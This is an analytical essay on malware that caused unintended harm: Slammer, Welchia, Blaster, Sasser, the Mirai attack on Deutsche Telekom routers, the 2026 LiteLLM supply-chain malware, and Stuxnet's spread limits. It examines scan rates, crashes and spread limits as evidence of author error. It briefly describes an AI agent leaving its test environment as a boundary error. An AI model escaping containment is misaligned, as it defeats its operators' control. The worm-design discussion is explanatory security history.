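The company that ran the plant had a firewall that blocked the port Slammer used. But a consultant who supplied one of its applications had a T1 line that connected to the corporate network behind the firewall. After infecting a server at the consultant's company, the worm came in through that line and spread to servers on the corporate network, which was connected to the plant's network. The plant's computer engineers did not know that Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier.

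Computers at the plant slowed during the morning as the worm's traffic overloaded the network. At 4:50 p.m., operators lost the safety parameter display, which gathers the plant's most important readings in one place, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. At 5:13 p.m., they lost the plant process computer for just over six hours. If those are local times, the display failed about 16 hours after Slammer had done most of its spreading.

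The NRC concluded that the losses burdened the operators but were not significant, because the systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. Markey (2003), a congressman on the committee overseeing energy, questioned this conclusion in a letter to the NRC's chairman. He asked why a plant would run a safety display that had no bearing on safety, and suggested that regulators had required such displays because monitoring equipment failed in the Three Mile Island accident.

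The reactor also had no fuel in it at the time, which the chairman had offered as reassurance. Markey replied that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". The absence of fuel explains why nothing worse could have happened that day, but it is little evidence of how operators would have managed with the reactor running.

### The same worm with a speed limit

The growth equation gives the following comparison between the worm as released and an otherwise identical version with a pause that limits each copy to 10 scans a second.

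| | As released | Capped at 10 scans a second |
|---|---|---|
| Early traffic from each host | 13 megabits a second | 32 kilobits a second |
| Doubling time | 10 seconds | 66 minutes |
| Time to infect half the vulnerable hosts | under 3 minutes | 18 hours |
| Time to infect 90 percent | just over 3 minutes | 21 hours |
| Traffic from all 75,000 hosts | 178 gigabits a second at the peak | 2.4 gigabits a second |

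The times in the middle column ignore congestion, so the real worm probably took somewhat longer over the last hosts.

A copy of Slammer with a speed limit would have used about 2 percent of a T1 line. Cash machines, check-in kiosks, the display at Davis-Besse and the switches at Berkeley would almost certainly have kept working. The missing limit therefore explains nearly all of the harm that made Slammer famous.

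The cap would have helped the owners of infected machines much less, since it would only have delayed the infections, though it would have made cleaning a host a little easier. Slammer existed only in memory, so a restart removed it, but a machine that went back online unpatched was likely to be reinfected. At the worm's peak, scans hit any given address every 78 seconds on average. With the cap, the average interval would have been about an hour and a half, long enough to install a patch.

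A slower Slammer might also have stayed hidden. Few administrators would notice 32 kilobits a second of traffic, and without failing cash machines they would have had no reason to look for it. Researchers who monitor unused addresses would have had a better chance of finding it. Ten hours after release, the capped worm would have infected about 540 hosts, and a monitor covering 65,000 addresses would have received a packet containing the whole worm about every 12 seconds, which researchers could then have analyzed.

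A speed limit would have mattered because Slammer was easy to block. Within an hour of the outbreak, many sites were discarding all traffic to its port, which hardly anyone needed for anything important. This relieved the networks but did not contain the worm, which had already infected almost every host it could. The same filters could have prevented most of the infections by a capped version that had reached fewer than 1 percent of vulnerable hosts. It is unclear whether anyone would have put them in place in time, on a weekend and with nothing visibly wrong.

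Slammer had no speed limit and no stopping time. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had spread for only ten minutes and then gone silent, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found. Such a worm would still have jammed networks for ten minutes, but it would have infected almost as many machines, leaving 75,000 of them with a dormant program that could do harm later.

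### Was the missing limit a mistake?

Since the author is unknown, any answer has to come from the code and the circumstances.

The speed required no special effort. Moore and colleagues observe that any simple loop sending single UDP packets will run as fast as the connection allows, unless the author deliberately slows it down. TCP slows down when a network is congested, but UDP doesn't, and Weaver and Ellis think building a UDP worm that could sense congestion would take significant engineering. A fixed pause would have been far simpler to add, taking perhaps a few dozen bytes at most.

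The author also had space to spare. Microsoft later asked Litchfield whether Slammer was written to be as small as possible, and Litchfield concluded that it wasn't, because one step in the code takes three bytes more than it needs. This is mild evidence that the author wasn't an expert trying to build the fastest possible worm. Litchfield also suspects that there were two authors, since half of the code sets values one way and half another. But copying could produce the same mixture of styles. Whoever wrote Slammer used Litchfield's own published demonstration as a template, and the Associated Press notes a resemblance to code that a virus writer called Lion had posted weeks earlier.

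The flood of traffic slowed the worm's own growth, but Slammer still infected nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes, so the slowdown was too small to count as evidence of a mistake. The attention it attracted would have hurt an author who wanted to keep control of the machines, but Slammer had no code for using them afterwards and disappeared when they restarted.

Somebody who wanted the greatest possible disruption would probably not have released Slammer at midnight on a Friday in New York. Panko thought the damage could have been much worse on a working day in Europe or the United States. But the author may have lived in Asia, or may have chosen that time because they were free on the weekend.

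Some of the consequences can't have been planned. Howard Schmidt, a White House adviser on computer security, acknowledged that the "collateral damage" had stunned even experts who had been warning about such attacks. The banks seem to have been surprised that cash machines depended on the same networks as vulnerable databases, so the worm's author could hardly have known it.

The speed was easy to discover, however. Panko reports that someone who tried Litchfield's code in 2002 saw it use up three quarters of the capacity of a 100-megabit switch in five seconds. Running Slammer on one spare computer would have shown something similar. Either the worm's author never did this, or saw the result and released the worm anyway. The borrowed code and the mistakes in the random-number generator suggest that the author worked quickly and tested little, so the earlier judgment by Weaver and colleagues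 that the speed was inadvertent seems somewhat more likely than not to be right.

### Welchia, a worm that installed patches

Welchia's author left out the same limit seven months later, but that worm's purpose is much clearer. On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in July. Welchia, also known as Nachi, followed a week later. It got in through the same flaw, or through another one in Microsoft's web server software, and then removed Blaster and installed the missing patch. It was also set to delete itself on 1 January 2004, according to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*.

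Welchia therefore had some of the limits a quiet worm needs. It had an end date, and the patch blocked further copies from getting in. But it had no effective limit on how fast it searched for new hosts.

Before attacking an address, Welchia sent it a ping, a short message used to check whether a computer is there. The worm tried to break in only if it received an answer, so it wasted less time on empty addresses. However, Ingevaldson (2003), an engineer at a security company, pointed out to fellow network operators that Welchia ran 300 scanning threads at once. If each thread waited three seconds for an answer, a single machine would send 100 pings a second.

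A record from a conference in Seoul suggests that this is about right. Philip Smith was helping to run the network at a meeting of Asia-Pacific internet operators when, on 19 August, the wireless service stopped completely. In *Catching Worms at APNIC16*, Smith (2003) describes finding many attendees' computers flooding the network with pings. The local network was carrying about 4 megabits a second in one direction and 3 in the other, too much for shared wireless equipment with a nominal capacity of 11. Smith estimated that 30 to 40 of about 180 machines were infected over the week. Three megabits a second would be about 4,000 of Welchia's 92-byte pings a second, or over 100 from each infected machine, if all were active and the pings made up all the traffic.

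That is only about a fortieth of Slammer's early rate. Welchia could still jam a network because dozens or thousands of hosts on it were often sending pings at once. The pings were also harder on equipment than their size suggests. Cisco's *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003) explains that some routers do extra work for the first packet to each new destination, and that a router may also send back an error message for every address that doesn't exist. Welchia constantly caused both kinds of work because it tried one new address after another.

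Welchia was easier to stop because it depended on pings. Smith blocked them at the router, and the wireless network became usable again. Cisco noted that this also prevented infections, because Welchia attacked only addresses that had answered a ping. But administrators use pings to find faults, and some universities blocked them entirely during an emergency.

### The damage from a helpful worm

The US Navy had kept Blaster out of its new intranet by updating its antivirus software, but it had not yet installed Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems and it wanted to test this one first. The antivirus software did not recognize Welchia, which got in days before the patch was due to go out, infected thousands of computers and brought web services for 50,000 to a near standstill. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the officers responsible for the network, called it a sort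 of inadvertent denial-of-service attack in Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Welchia did almost nothing but harm on this network because it had little or no Blaster to remove.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, Blaster and Welchia together disrupted the network for two days. In Nextgov's *Plugging security holes* (2004), Robert McFarland, the department's head of information technology, called that "pretty devastating" for an organization of its size. This doesn't show how much each worm contributed.

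Several universities also reported serious network degradation, which Pearson (2003) relayed in *Urgent*, an alert to campus security staff. Rowe (2003), who ran technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, replied that Welchia had created a storm of pings "that effectively stopped all traffic", although the university was also dealing with the effects of a power outage. The next day Pearson shared a graph showing a sharp rise in ping replies on Abilene, a network that linked American research universities, but cautioned that something other than Welchia might have contributed.

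Weaver and Ellis judge that Welchia disrupted networks far more than Blaster, the worm it was removing, did. Blaster scanned slowly over ordinary TCP connections, while Welchia had what they call a faulty ping scanner. This compares only network damage, and Blaster harmed its hosts in other ways.

They also doubt that Welchia's author meant well. The worm opened a back door on the machines it infected, and attackers routinely patch the hole they came in through to keep rivals out. On this view, Welchia installed the patch to avoid infecting a machine twice, and removed Blaster because Blaster made machines unstable. Patching alone is therefore poor evidence of good intentions. But the end date is difficult to explain if the author wanted to keep the machines. The back door may also be weaker evidence of bad intentions than it sounds, since Cisco says Welchia used the ports it opened to copy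 its files to new hosts. It seems a little more likely that the author was trying to help, but did so clumsily, than that the author wanted to take over the machines.

Whether Welchia was written to help people or to steal their machines, it is a much clearer case of a mistake than Slammer. Someone trying to help would not have wanted to shut down people's networks, and a thief would not have wanted administrators across the country hunting for the stolen machines. Only someone who set out to jam networks would have been pleased with the result, and such a person had no reason to install patches.

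A worm's author might excuse the lack of a speed limit by arguing that a worm sent to fight another worm has to be fast. Weaver and Ellis simulated such a race, with 300,000 vulnerable machines and two worms that each sent 200 scans a second. When the protective worm started after the hostile one had infected 0.01 percent of the machines, it saved fewer than 3 percent of the machines in the typical run. Even if both started at the same moment, it would save only half on average.

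But Welchia came a week after Blaster, when Blaster had already spread and only cleanup remained, so a limit would have hindered it very little. Blaster reportedly infected more than 120,000 computers in its first 36 hours. With that many vulnerable machines and a cap of 10 pings a second, the growth equation gives about 14 hours to reach nine tenths of them. This estimate is rough, because the equation assumes random scanning and Smith's records show Welchia working through runs of neighboring addresses. Still, the author was prepared to leave the worm running until January and could have accepted a delay of about a day.

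With that cap, 40 infected laptops in Seoul would have sent about 0.3 megabits of pings a second, which the wireless network would have handled. The Navy's web services would probably have kept running too. But Welchia would still have restarted other people's computers without warning and installed a patch that their administrators might still have been testing. Weaver and Ellis point out that restarting a critical machine to install a patch can do more damage than leaving it infected, if it is otherwise running normally.

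## Crashing the machines they meant to occupy

The Blaster worm restarted computers by accident. Welchia, which removed Blaster, also restarted them, but did so to finish installing a patch. Several later programs have disabled machines that their authors needed to keep running.

A crash stops an infected machine from scanning for new targets and alerts its owner, so when a worm's author is silent, crashes are about the best evidence of a mistake that anyone else can get. Even a saboteur, who may welcome flooded networks like Slammer's, gains little from a machine that crashes when attacked, because it can't pass the worm on.

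A worm that crashes a machine on arrival has no time to spread from it. Code Red II crashed machines running Windows NT, so it could spread only on Windows 2000, and Paxson lists the crash as a bug. Paxson also describes Witty, a worm of March 2004 that was destructive by design but corrupted random parts of the disk slowly enough to leave each machine time to infect others. Witty reached all 12,000 or so vulnerable hosts in 75 minutes.

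### Blaster's guess

Blaster, released on 11 August 2003, attacked Remote Procedure Call, a Windows service that lets a program on one computer run procedures on another. Code Red and Slammer had attacked server software, but this service ran by default on ordinary desktops. Errata Security's *10 years of Blaster* (2013) estimates that there were more than 100 million of them. Robert Graham, who wrote that article, was chief scientist at a security company when the worm struck. He translated Blaster back into readable code and added comments on what its unknown programmer was probably thinking, and yorickdewid (2015) reposted the result as *Blaster worm source*.

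The flaw let an overlong request overwrite the service's memory. To take control, the request had to send the service to one exact spot in memory, which differed between Windows 2000 and Windows XP. In the published attack program that Blaster's author copied, the user chose the Windows version. Blaster ran without a user, so each copy picked a version at random when it started, XP 80 percent of the time and Windows 2000 otherwise, and used that choice for every attack. If the choice was wrong for the target, the service jumped to a place with no usable instructions and crashed. Windows then typically displayed a countdown of about a minute and restarted.

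The odds were very different for XP and Windows 2000 owners. Suppose each attack on a machine comes from a different copy and the machine restarts unpatched after every crash. On average, an XP machine then crashes once for every four infections, while a Windows 2000 machine crashes four times before a copy with the right guess arrives. If the two versions are equally common, half of all attacks crash a machine without infecting it.

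Two details in the code suggest that the author didn't want the worm to trigger shutdowns. Each copy checks for a marker named "BILLY", which indicates that the computer is already infected, and quits if it finds one. A copy also waits for an internet connection before it does anything else, because otherwise a computer with a dial-up modem would keep prompting its owner to dial. In his notes, Graham takes that line of code as a sign that the author had tested the worm at least a little. An author who suppressed a dialing prompt probably didn't want a shutdown countdown on the screen.

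The code contains the odds, so the author knew that the worm was guessing. The crashes therefore look more like a wrong estimate than a coding error. The author accepted some failed attacks, and probably underestimated either how many there would be or how much attention each would attract. Thomas (2003), writing to a mailing list from South Africa two days after the release, reasonably supposed that the attack code left the service running, because otherwise many administrators would notice much sooner.

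### An attack without enough attackers

Starting on 16 August, infected machines were supposed to flood windowsupdate.com with connection requests. CERT/CC (2003), a computer emergency center at Carnegie Mellon University, confirmed this function in the laboratory. The planned flood is the best evidence of what the author wanted the machines for, and it required them to stay infected and running for at least five days.

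The crashes worked against that plan, because machines that kept restarting added little to the flood and those that crashed without being infected added nothing. The countdown also gave owners a reason to act before the 16th. A monitor covering 1/256 of the internet's addresses recorded the worm's activity peaking within about eight hours and then falling for some four days, halving roughly every 12 hours. Internet providers' filters caused part of this decline. The attack itself failed because windowsupdate.com only forwarded visitors to the real update site, so Microsoft could shut the address down.

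The restarts also hindered repairs. CERT/CC had reports of machines that could not stay connected long enough to download the patch. Even people who noticed the symptoms immediately did not always recognize a worm. ACM Queue describes a company whose payment systems began failing in stores. Its developers looked for a fault in their own application. Four hours after the first calls, with more than 100 systems down, a member of the security team told them about a worm.

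### How far Blaster spread

Estimates of Blaster's reach differ about a hundredfold. The address monitor recorded at most 106,000 infected addresses in a day. Graham puts the total at well over 10 million and calls estimates near 100,000 nonsense, because the US Defense Department alone had more infections than that. Microsoft said its removal tool cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004. Braverman, a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Win32/Blaster* that the worm had copied itself to more computers than any other malicious software in history.

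These figures measure different things. The monitor counted addresses that scanned it on a single day and missed machines whose scans a firewall blocked. Microsoft counted machines it cleaned months later. Paxson adds that most of the infections were really Welchia's. There were probably several million infections over the first half year, but only a small part of them would have been visible at any one time.

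The cost is even less certain. A survey of 19 research universities found that they spent an average of about $300,000 each over five weeks to recover from Blaster and its variants. Graham's notes also list Blaster as a partial cause of the blackout that hit the northeastern United States and Canada that August. Two years later, Paxson listed this only as a possibility, with a question mark, so the blackout should not be included in any total of Blaster's costs.

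Graham thought that a competent version would have taken down the internet for a few hours, mainly because of another defect in Blaster. After a successful attack, the new host fetched the worm in about 12 pieces, and Blaster never resent a lost one. If the network loses a share q of its packets, the whole file arrives with probability (1−q)^12, which is 89 percent when 1 in 100 packets is lost but only 16 percent when 1 in 7 is. A failed transfer could leave the machine with a disabled service and no worm.

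Congestion would therefore have slowed Blaster before it could choke the network. But Graham gave conflicting accounts of how much congestion there was. In his 2003 notes, he wrote that Blaster caused none on the main long-distance links, but in 2013 he wrote that the internet had been dropping 1 in 7 packets. The earlier statement is more believable, because he derived the 1 in 7 figure from the number of pieces, which he had by then reduced to seven. His forecast that the network would collapse remains a guess.

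If the author had corrected only the version guess, the worm would have caused far fewer restarts and avoided the worst of the disruption. If the two versions were equally common, it would also have spread up to twice as fast. Owners would have had less reason to look for it.

### Sasser

Sasser struck on 1 May 2004 through a flaw in a different Windows service, which handles logins and security settings. Owners saw the same kind of shutdown countdown. According to Mail & Guardian's *Court hears how teenage introvert created Sasser worm* (2005), the worm crippled hospitals, closed banks, stopped planes and trains, and delayed the mail in Taiwan. JURIST's *Sasser computer worm creator confesses in German trial* (2005) also lists the British Coastguard and Goldman Sachs among those affected. It estimates that the worm affected nearly 1 million systems, while DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light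 Sentence* (2005) says up to 18 million. These estimates are too far apart to work out the damage per machine.

Sven Jaschan, a German who had turned 18 around the time of the release, wrote Sasser. The Register's *Sasser author admits guilt* (2005) reported that he told police he had written both Sasser and the original NetSky worm. He later gave the court a detailed account, according to Computer Weekly's *Sasser author issues courtroom confession*, but behind closed doors because the court treated him as a juvenile. Fox News' *Teen confesses to creating Sasser worm* quoted the court's spokeswoman as saying that he had "admitted to the alleged offenses in every detail". The charges included computer sabotage. His confession establishes that he wrote the worm, but not whether he wanted machines to restart.

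The crashes are the main evidence of a mistake, but the evidence is weaker than in Blaster's case, where the planned attack shows what the machines were for. An 18-year-old who wanted to make an impression might have been pleased to see banks close, but he could have prolonged that effect if the machines had crashed only after passing the worm on.

### Routers that could not be infected

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices controlled remotely, usually to flood a target with traffic. Mirai, a program whose source code was public, built botnets from devices such as cameras and home routers by trying common passwords. In November 2016, a Briton named Daniel Kaye was running a version that could also break into devices by another method.

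That route came from a 7 November blog post about a router that the Irish provider Eir supplied to its customers. As Ullrich (2016) explains in *TR-069 NewNTPServer Exploits*, an attacker could send the router a command in place of a time server's name, and the router would execute it. The command made the router download Mirai, which then scanned for more routers. This variant was a worm in the sense used here, although new hosts fetched the program from a few central servers instead of from the router that attacked them.

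On Sunday 27 November, Deutsche Telekom customers across Germany began losing their connections. The company's *13 answers to attack on routers* puts the number affected at around 900,000, or about 4 percent of its customers. Accounts of how long the outage lasted range from several hours to two days. The company estimated the damage at two million euros.

Deutsche Telekom first blamed a coding error that supposedly made the attack crash the routers instead of installing the malware. A spokesman called the malware "badly programmed" and said that a working version would have had much worse consequences, according to NPR's *British hacker known as Spiderman sentenced over cyberattack* (2017). The security company Comsecuris then tested one of the affected models and found that it did not have the flaw the attack targeted. The attack was designed for routers running Linux. This model ran a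 different operating system and lacked the program that the command used to download files, according to Tripwire's *Peter Parker just hacked 900000 routers*. Correcting the malware's download command therefore could not have made it work on this model.

Comsecuris found that the router slowed down and hung even under moderate load. Mirai's scans alone could therefore have disabled it. Ullrich, who taught at the security training organization SANS, told KrebsOnSecurity (2016) that some devices without the flaw had gone down from the "sheer number of incoming connections". Deutsche Telekom later gave the same explanation in *Judgment reached on the 2016 router attack* (2017). The company had an interest in denying that criminals had taken over its routers, but Comsecuris's test supports its explanation. *Briton sorry he hacked a million routers* (Walsh, 2017) still described the routers as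 infected, which appears to be wrong.

The load on each router may not have been very heavy. Ullrich found that the malware reached a vulnerable device within five to ten minutes after it was plugged in. If attempts came only every few minutes, a sturdier router would have handled them easily, so Mirai's aggressive scanning was only part of the cause. The routers also had a defect, and their remote maintenance port was open to the whole internet. Deutsche Telekom responded by filtering traffic to that port and releasing new router software. *The "open interface" myth* says that the software made the affected models more robust.

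AFP's *Briton faces court over Deutsche Telekom cyber attack* (2017) reported that Kaye told the court the attack was "the worst mistake of my life". He said a Liberian telecommunications company had paid him $10,000 for a botnet to use against a competitor. According to SecurityWeek, he wanted the money for a good start to married life, and Deutsche Telekom had not been his main target. Infosecurity Magazine's *British Man Confesses to Deutsche Telekom Mirai Attack* adds that he had not planned to knock the routers offline. His lawyer said Kaye had downloaded the source code, and described his client's implementation as "amateurish". The court gave Kaye a suspended sentence of one year and eight months.

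Kaye's account was self-serving, but it fits the facts, because a hung router cannot be used to attack targets in Liberia. Someone using the nickname "Bestbuy" had also claimed responsibility and apologized to reporters shortly after the outage, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017). That was months before the arrest, when no trial was pending.

Kaye's client had ordered a botnet, and the German outage was an accident. Slower scanning would probably have prevented nearly all of that outage, but it would have done much less for the owners of routers that did have the flaw. Deutsche Telekom assumes the attack succeeded on several hundred thousand devices worldwide, and Ullrich guessed that it might have added one to two million to Mirai's botnets.

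### The LiteLLM malware

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets programs use AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, someone who had taken over a maintainer's account uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. According to asadani (2026), the attacker uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

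The best account of the attack is *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the company that discovered it. Version 1.82.8 of litellm included a file that ran whenever Python started. The malware in it collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a server with a plausible name. To do this, it started another Python process, which also ran the file and so launched the malware again.

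Programmers call this a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine runs out of resources. FutureSearch describes the growth as exponential, so at least some copies must have started more than one other, since the number would have grown steadily if each had started exactly one. One of FutureSearch's engineers had installed a code editor plugin that brought in LiteLLM without anyone requesting it, and the machine ran out of memory and crashed. The engineer traced the cause with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

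FutureSearch calls the fork bomb a bug. This is surely right, since an attacker gains nothing by crashing a machine before the stolen data has left it. The error resembles the one in the Morris worm, whose copies piled up on the same machine. A check for a running copy, like Blaster's "BILLY" marker, would have prevented the fork bomb.

The LiteLLM malware was not a worm. It reached its first machines because people, or their software, installed a package. The copies that caused the crash were all processes on one computer. The malware tried to move between computers only if it found the right credentials for a cluster (a group of machines managed together), in which case it tried to install a back door on every machine in the cluster. FutureSearch does not describe any way for those machines to then infect others outside the cluster.

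SolaScript (2026), in *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, reports about 47,000 downloads in the 46 minutes before anyone noticed. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this is not a count of infected computers. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) argues that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed and would still be stealing data. The claim that the theft would still be going on is a guess, but the first malicious version, 1.82.7, gives the argument some support. It had been available for longer than 1.82.8, yet FutureSearch added it to its warning only after finding the faulty startup file in 1.82.8.

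### Who noticed, and how soon

| | What the author wanted | What went wrong | Who noticed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaster, 2003 | Machines for an attack on Microsoft's update site | A wrong guess about the Windows version crashed a service | Owners of restarting computers | The same day, though some took hours to find the cause |
| Sasser, 2004 | Unclear | The attack crashed a Windows service | Owners of restarting computers | As soon as the countdown appeared |
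| Deutsche Telekom, 2016 | Routers for a botnet | Scanning overloaded routers that it could not infect | Customers who lost their connections | The same day |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Passwords and access keys | The malware kept restarting itself | An engineer whose machine crashed | Within about an hour of the release |

In all four cases, ordinary users or engineers saw the failure without special monitoring, but connecting it to the right cause was harder. In the Deutsche Telekom case, the first official explanation was wrong even though hundreds of thousands of people had the same problem.

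### When a crash adds harm and when it limits it

A crash adds to the total harm if the program keeps spreading anyway, as Blaster did. In the worm's first hours, the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes. To cancel that growth, crashes would have had to permanently disable infected machines after an average of 13 minutes. But Blaster set itself to run whenever Windows started, so a restart only interrupted it. Machines that had crashed without being infected came back a minute later, still vulnerable.

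The harm also grows when an attack disables machines that its author could never have used. Kaye's botnet could only take over devices with a particular flaw, but its scans caused an outage on any router that hung under them. For a hospital or a shop, an hour without a working computer may be worse than a hidden program that does nothing to the computer. For a victim of the LiteLLM malware, a crash was less harmful than a stolen access key, since the crash lost some unsaved work and the key could have opened the company's whole network.

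A crash limits the harm if it leads someone to the cause and that person can cut off the source. The LiteLLM attack depended on a single site, PyPI, and once PyPI blocked the package, no new victims could download the malicious versions from there. Blaster had no central source. Its crashes alerted people everywhere, but each machine still needed its own patch, which the crashes made harder to download.

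Graham argues that Blaster was nevertheless the best thing that could have happened to the internet, because the cleanup blocked the route that better-written worms could have used. He credits Blaster with the new firewalls that kept Sasser from reaching as many machines a year later. Microsoft also revised its emergency procedures after Blaster, which it might not have done after a quieter worm. A company employee in eWeek's *Sasser* credited the improved procedures with cutting Microsoft's recovery time from 38 days for Blaster to five for Sasser.

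## Leaving the intended area: the Xerox PARC worm, Stuxnet and NotPetya

A boundary error lets a program run where its author didn't intend, or for longer than intended. Daniel Kaye wanted his botnet for an attack in Liberia, but nothing in his version of Mirai kept it from spreading to Germany. Code Red kept running after its stopping date. An AI agent that leaves its test environment also fits the definition if its operator meant to keep it inside.

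Spread beyond the target alone doesn't show an error. An author may accept infecting other people's computers if that is the only way to reach the target. To tell the difference, it helps to know whether the code contained a limit that failed, whether the program could have done its job without leaving the intended area, and whether the extra spread hurt the author's own plans.

### A research worm at Xerox

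Shoch and Hupp ran their worms at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a network. Most sat idle at night, running a memory test. The worms borrowed these machines with their users' consent. A copy of the worm checked whether a machine was free, and if it was, the machine restarted over the network and loaded the worm. A worm could not interrupt a program that somebody was using. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software needed to write to disks, because users sometimes left disks in their machines and writing on one would have been a "profoundly antisocial act".

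Each copy also stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. The copies regularly exchanged status messages, and if one stopped sending them, the others replaced it.

One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines to test this mechanism. The next morning they found that dozens of machines had stopped working. When someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine again, loaded itself and crashed.

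Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy had become damaged as the worm moved around, so that its start-up code failed on every new machine. This fits the symptoms well, because start-up code runs only once, and a copy damaged after it had started could keep working and pass the damage on. The limit on the worm's size would not have helped, because it counted only live copies. Whenever a machine crashed when a copy arrived, the worm remained below its target size and went on to the next address.

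Nobody could tell which machines still held a working copy of the worm, and some that might were behind locked doors. The researchers sent their stop message from a separate control program, and every copy stopped at once, but 100 crashed Altos remained. Nobody could restart them over the network, so somebody had to walk to each one.

Worms could also take over too many machines when no copy was damaged. A faulty link might carry messages in only one direction, so that one copy detected no problem while the other searched for a replacement. Similarly, if a break in the network cable separated the two halves of a two-machine worm, each half treated the other as lost and replaced it, leaving two worms on the network when the cable worked again.

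The researchers concluded that a worm that reacted to every lost message would take over machines it didn't need, while one that reacted slowly might die out. They made the copies exchange more information and check it more carefully. A copy that repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others would shut itself down, on the assumption that it was the cause. After the initial test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month, although Shoch and Hupp admitted that they still didn't fully understand the runaway growth.

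If their guess is right, the cause of the crash was closest to a missing limit. The program did not check that a copy was intact before passing it on or cap the number of failed attempts, though every line it did contain could have been correct. The error accounts for all of the harm, since a worm that worked properly released the machines it had used. The harm was small, mainly a morning spent restarting computers, because the worm took only idle machines and could not access their disks.

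### The limits in Stuxnet

Stuxnet's authors had nobody's permission, but they built in more limits than most worm authors. The worm reprogrammed Siemens controllers at Iran's Natanz plant to sabotage the centrifuges they ran, which are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the worm in, for instance on a USB drive. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010.

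The security company Symantec took the worm apart and found several limits, though each of them left a way to spread.

| Limit in the code | What it left open |
|---|---|
| A copy on a USB drive deletes itself after infecting three computers | Each of those computers can infect other drives |
| A computer infects USB drives only during its first 21 days with the worm | Every newly infected computer gets 21 days of its own |
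| The worm stops infecting computers and drives on 24 June 2012 | The version of March 2010 had more than two years to spread |
| Attacks over a network work only at close range, within a local network | Companies that work together exchange drives and files |
| The sabotage code runs only on a matching set of Siemens controllers | The worm still spreads to other Windows computers |

These limits slow the spread but don't cap the total number of infections. Suppose each infected computer passes the worm to just one USB drive, and each drive infects the three computers it is allowed. Starting from ten infections, the total exceeds 12,000 in the seventh generation. At three weeks per generation, that takes about five months.

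A limit on the length of the chain of infections would have worked better, and Stuxnet already collected the data for one. Each time it infected a computer, it added the computer's name, domain and the time to a record it carried. A copy could therefore have counted the computers between itself and the first one, and stopped spreading after, say, ten. But Stuxnet's authors may not have known how many steps it would take to reach the plant, and too low a limit would have kept it from getting there.

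By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers with addresses in more than 155 countries, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. The real total was higher, because Symantec could see only computers that could contact the worm's control servers, and Iran seems to have blocked those connections in August. The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book on Stuxnet, put the total in the millions in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), but added that nobody knows the exact number.

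Symantec used the records inside 3,280 collected Stuxnet samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. Because the samples came from whoever happened to submit them, they are more reliable evidence of where the known chains of infection began than of how large each chain grew.

### The engineer's computer

The best-known account of how Stuxnet escaped is David Sanger's New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012). The American, European and Israeli officials he interviewed, who all refused to be named, described Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli weapon that was never supposed to leave the machines at Natanz.

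In the summer of 2010, according to Sanger, senior officials told President Obama that Stuxnet had escaped the plant. An error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant. One of the officials suspected that a change made by the Israelis was responsible, and Vice President Biden agreed. But Sanger wrote that it was unclear who had introduced the error.

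Technical specialists objected almost immediately. Dale Peterson (2012), in *NY Times Stuxnet Article*, found something "very wrong" with the idea that a coding error had let Stuxnet escape. Ralph Langner, who had analyzed the worm's attack on the controllers, thought it had entered Natanz from outside rather than escaped from it. He suspected that one of Sanger's sources was blaming somebody else for an unanticipated side effect of the design.

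The worm's records favor Langner's account. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reported that Liam O'Murchu, one of the Symantec researchers, used them to conclude that every infection began outside the plant. In principle, a chain of infections that began at an outside company could have passed into Natanz and out again on an engineer's computer. But the worm was already on computers outside the plant, so it could have spread around the world without escaping from Natanz.

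Some of Stuxnet's infections outside Natanz were part of the plan. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's explanation that the attackers infected contractors who had legitimate access to the plant and weaker security, and who sooner or later carried the worm inside.

*Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces a more detailed case made by Larry Constantine, who had helped design programming tools for Siemens controllers. He argued that an engineer's computer could not have caught the worm from a controller, because the controllers held only the sabotage code, not the part that spreads. One reader replied that the computer could have caught it from another machine on the same network. Constantine answered that engineers disconnect a computer from everything else before attaching it to a controller.

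His point about the controllers seems sound, but he overstated the rest. He said that Stuxnet was never widespread, which seems inconsistent with infections in 155 countries. He also said that its last revision dated from March 2010, although Symantec had found one from April. He acknowledged that he might have some details wrong.

Another technical problem with Sanger's story is that it requires the worm to have been supposed to check whether it had left the plant. None of the conditions for spreading that Symantec lists tests whether a computer is at Natanz. If the authors wanted such a test, they left it out, so the error would be a missing limit rather than a faulty line of code.

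### More ways to spread

Zetter gives a different explanation in her testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security. She says the attackers "got reckless" and gave the second version of the worm too many ways to spread.

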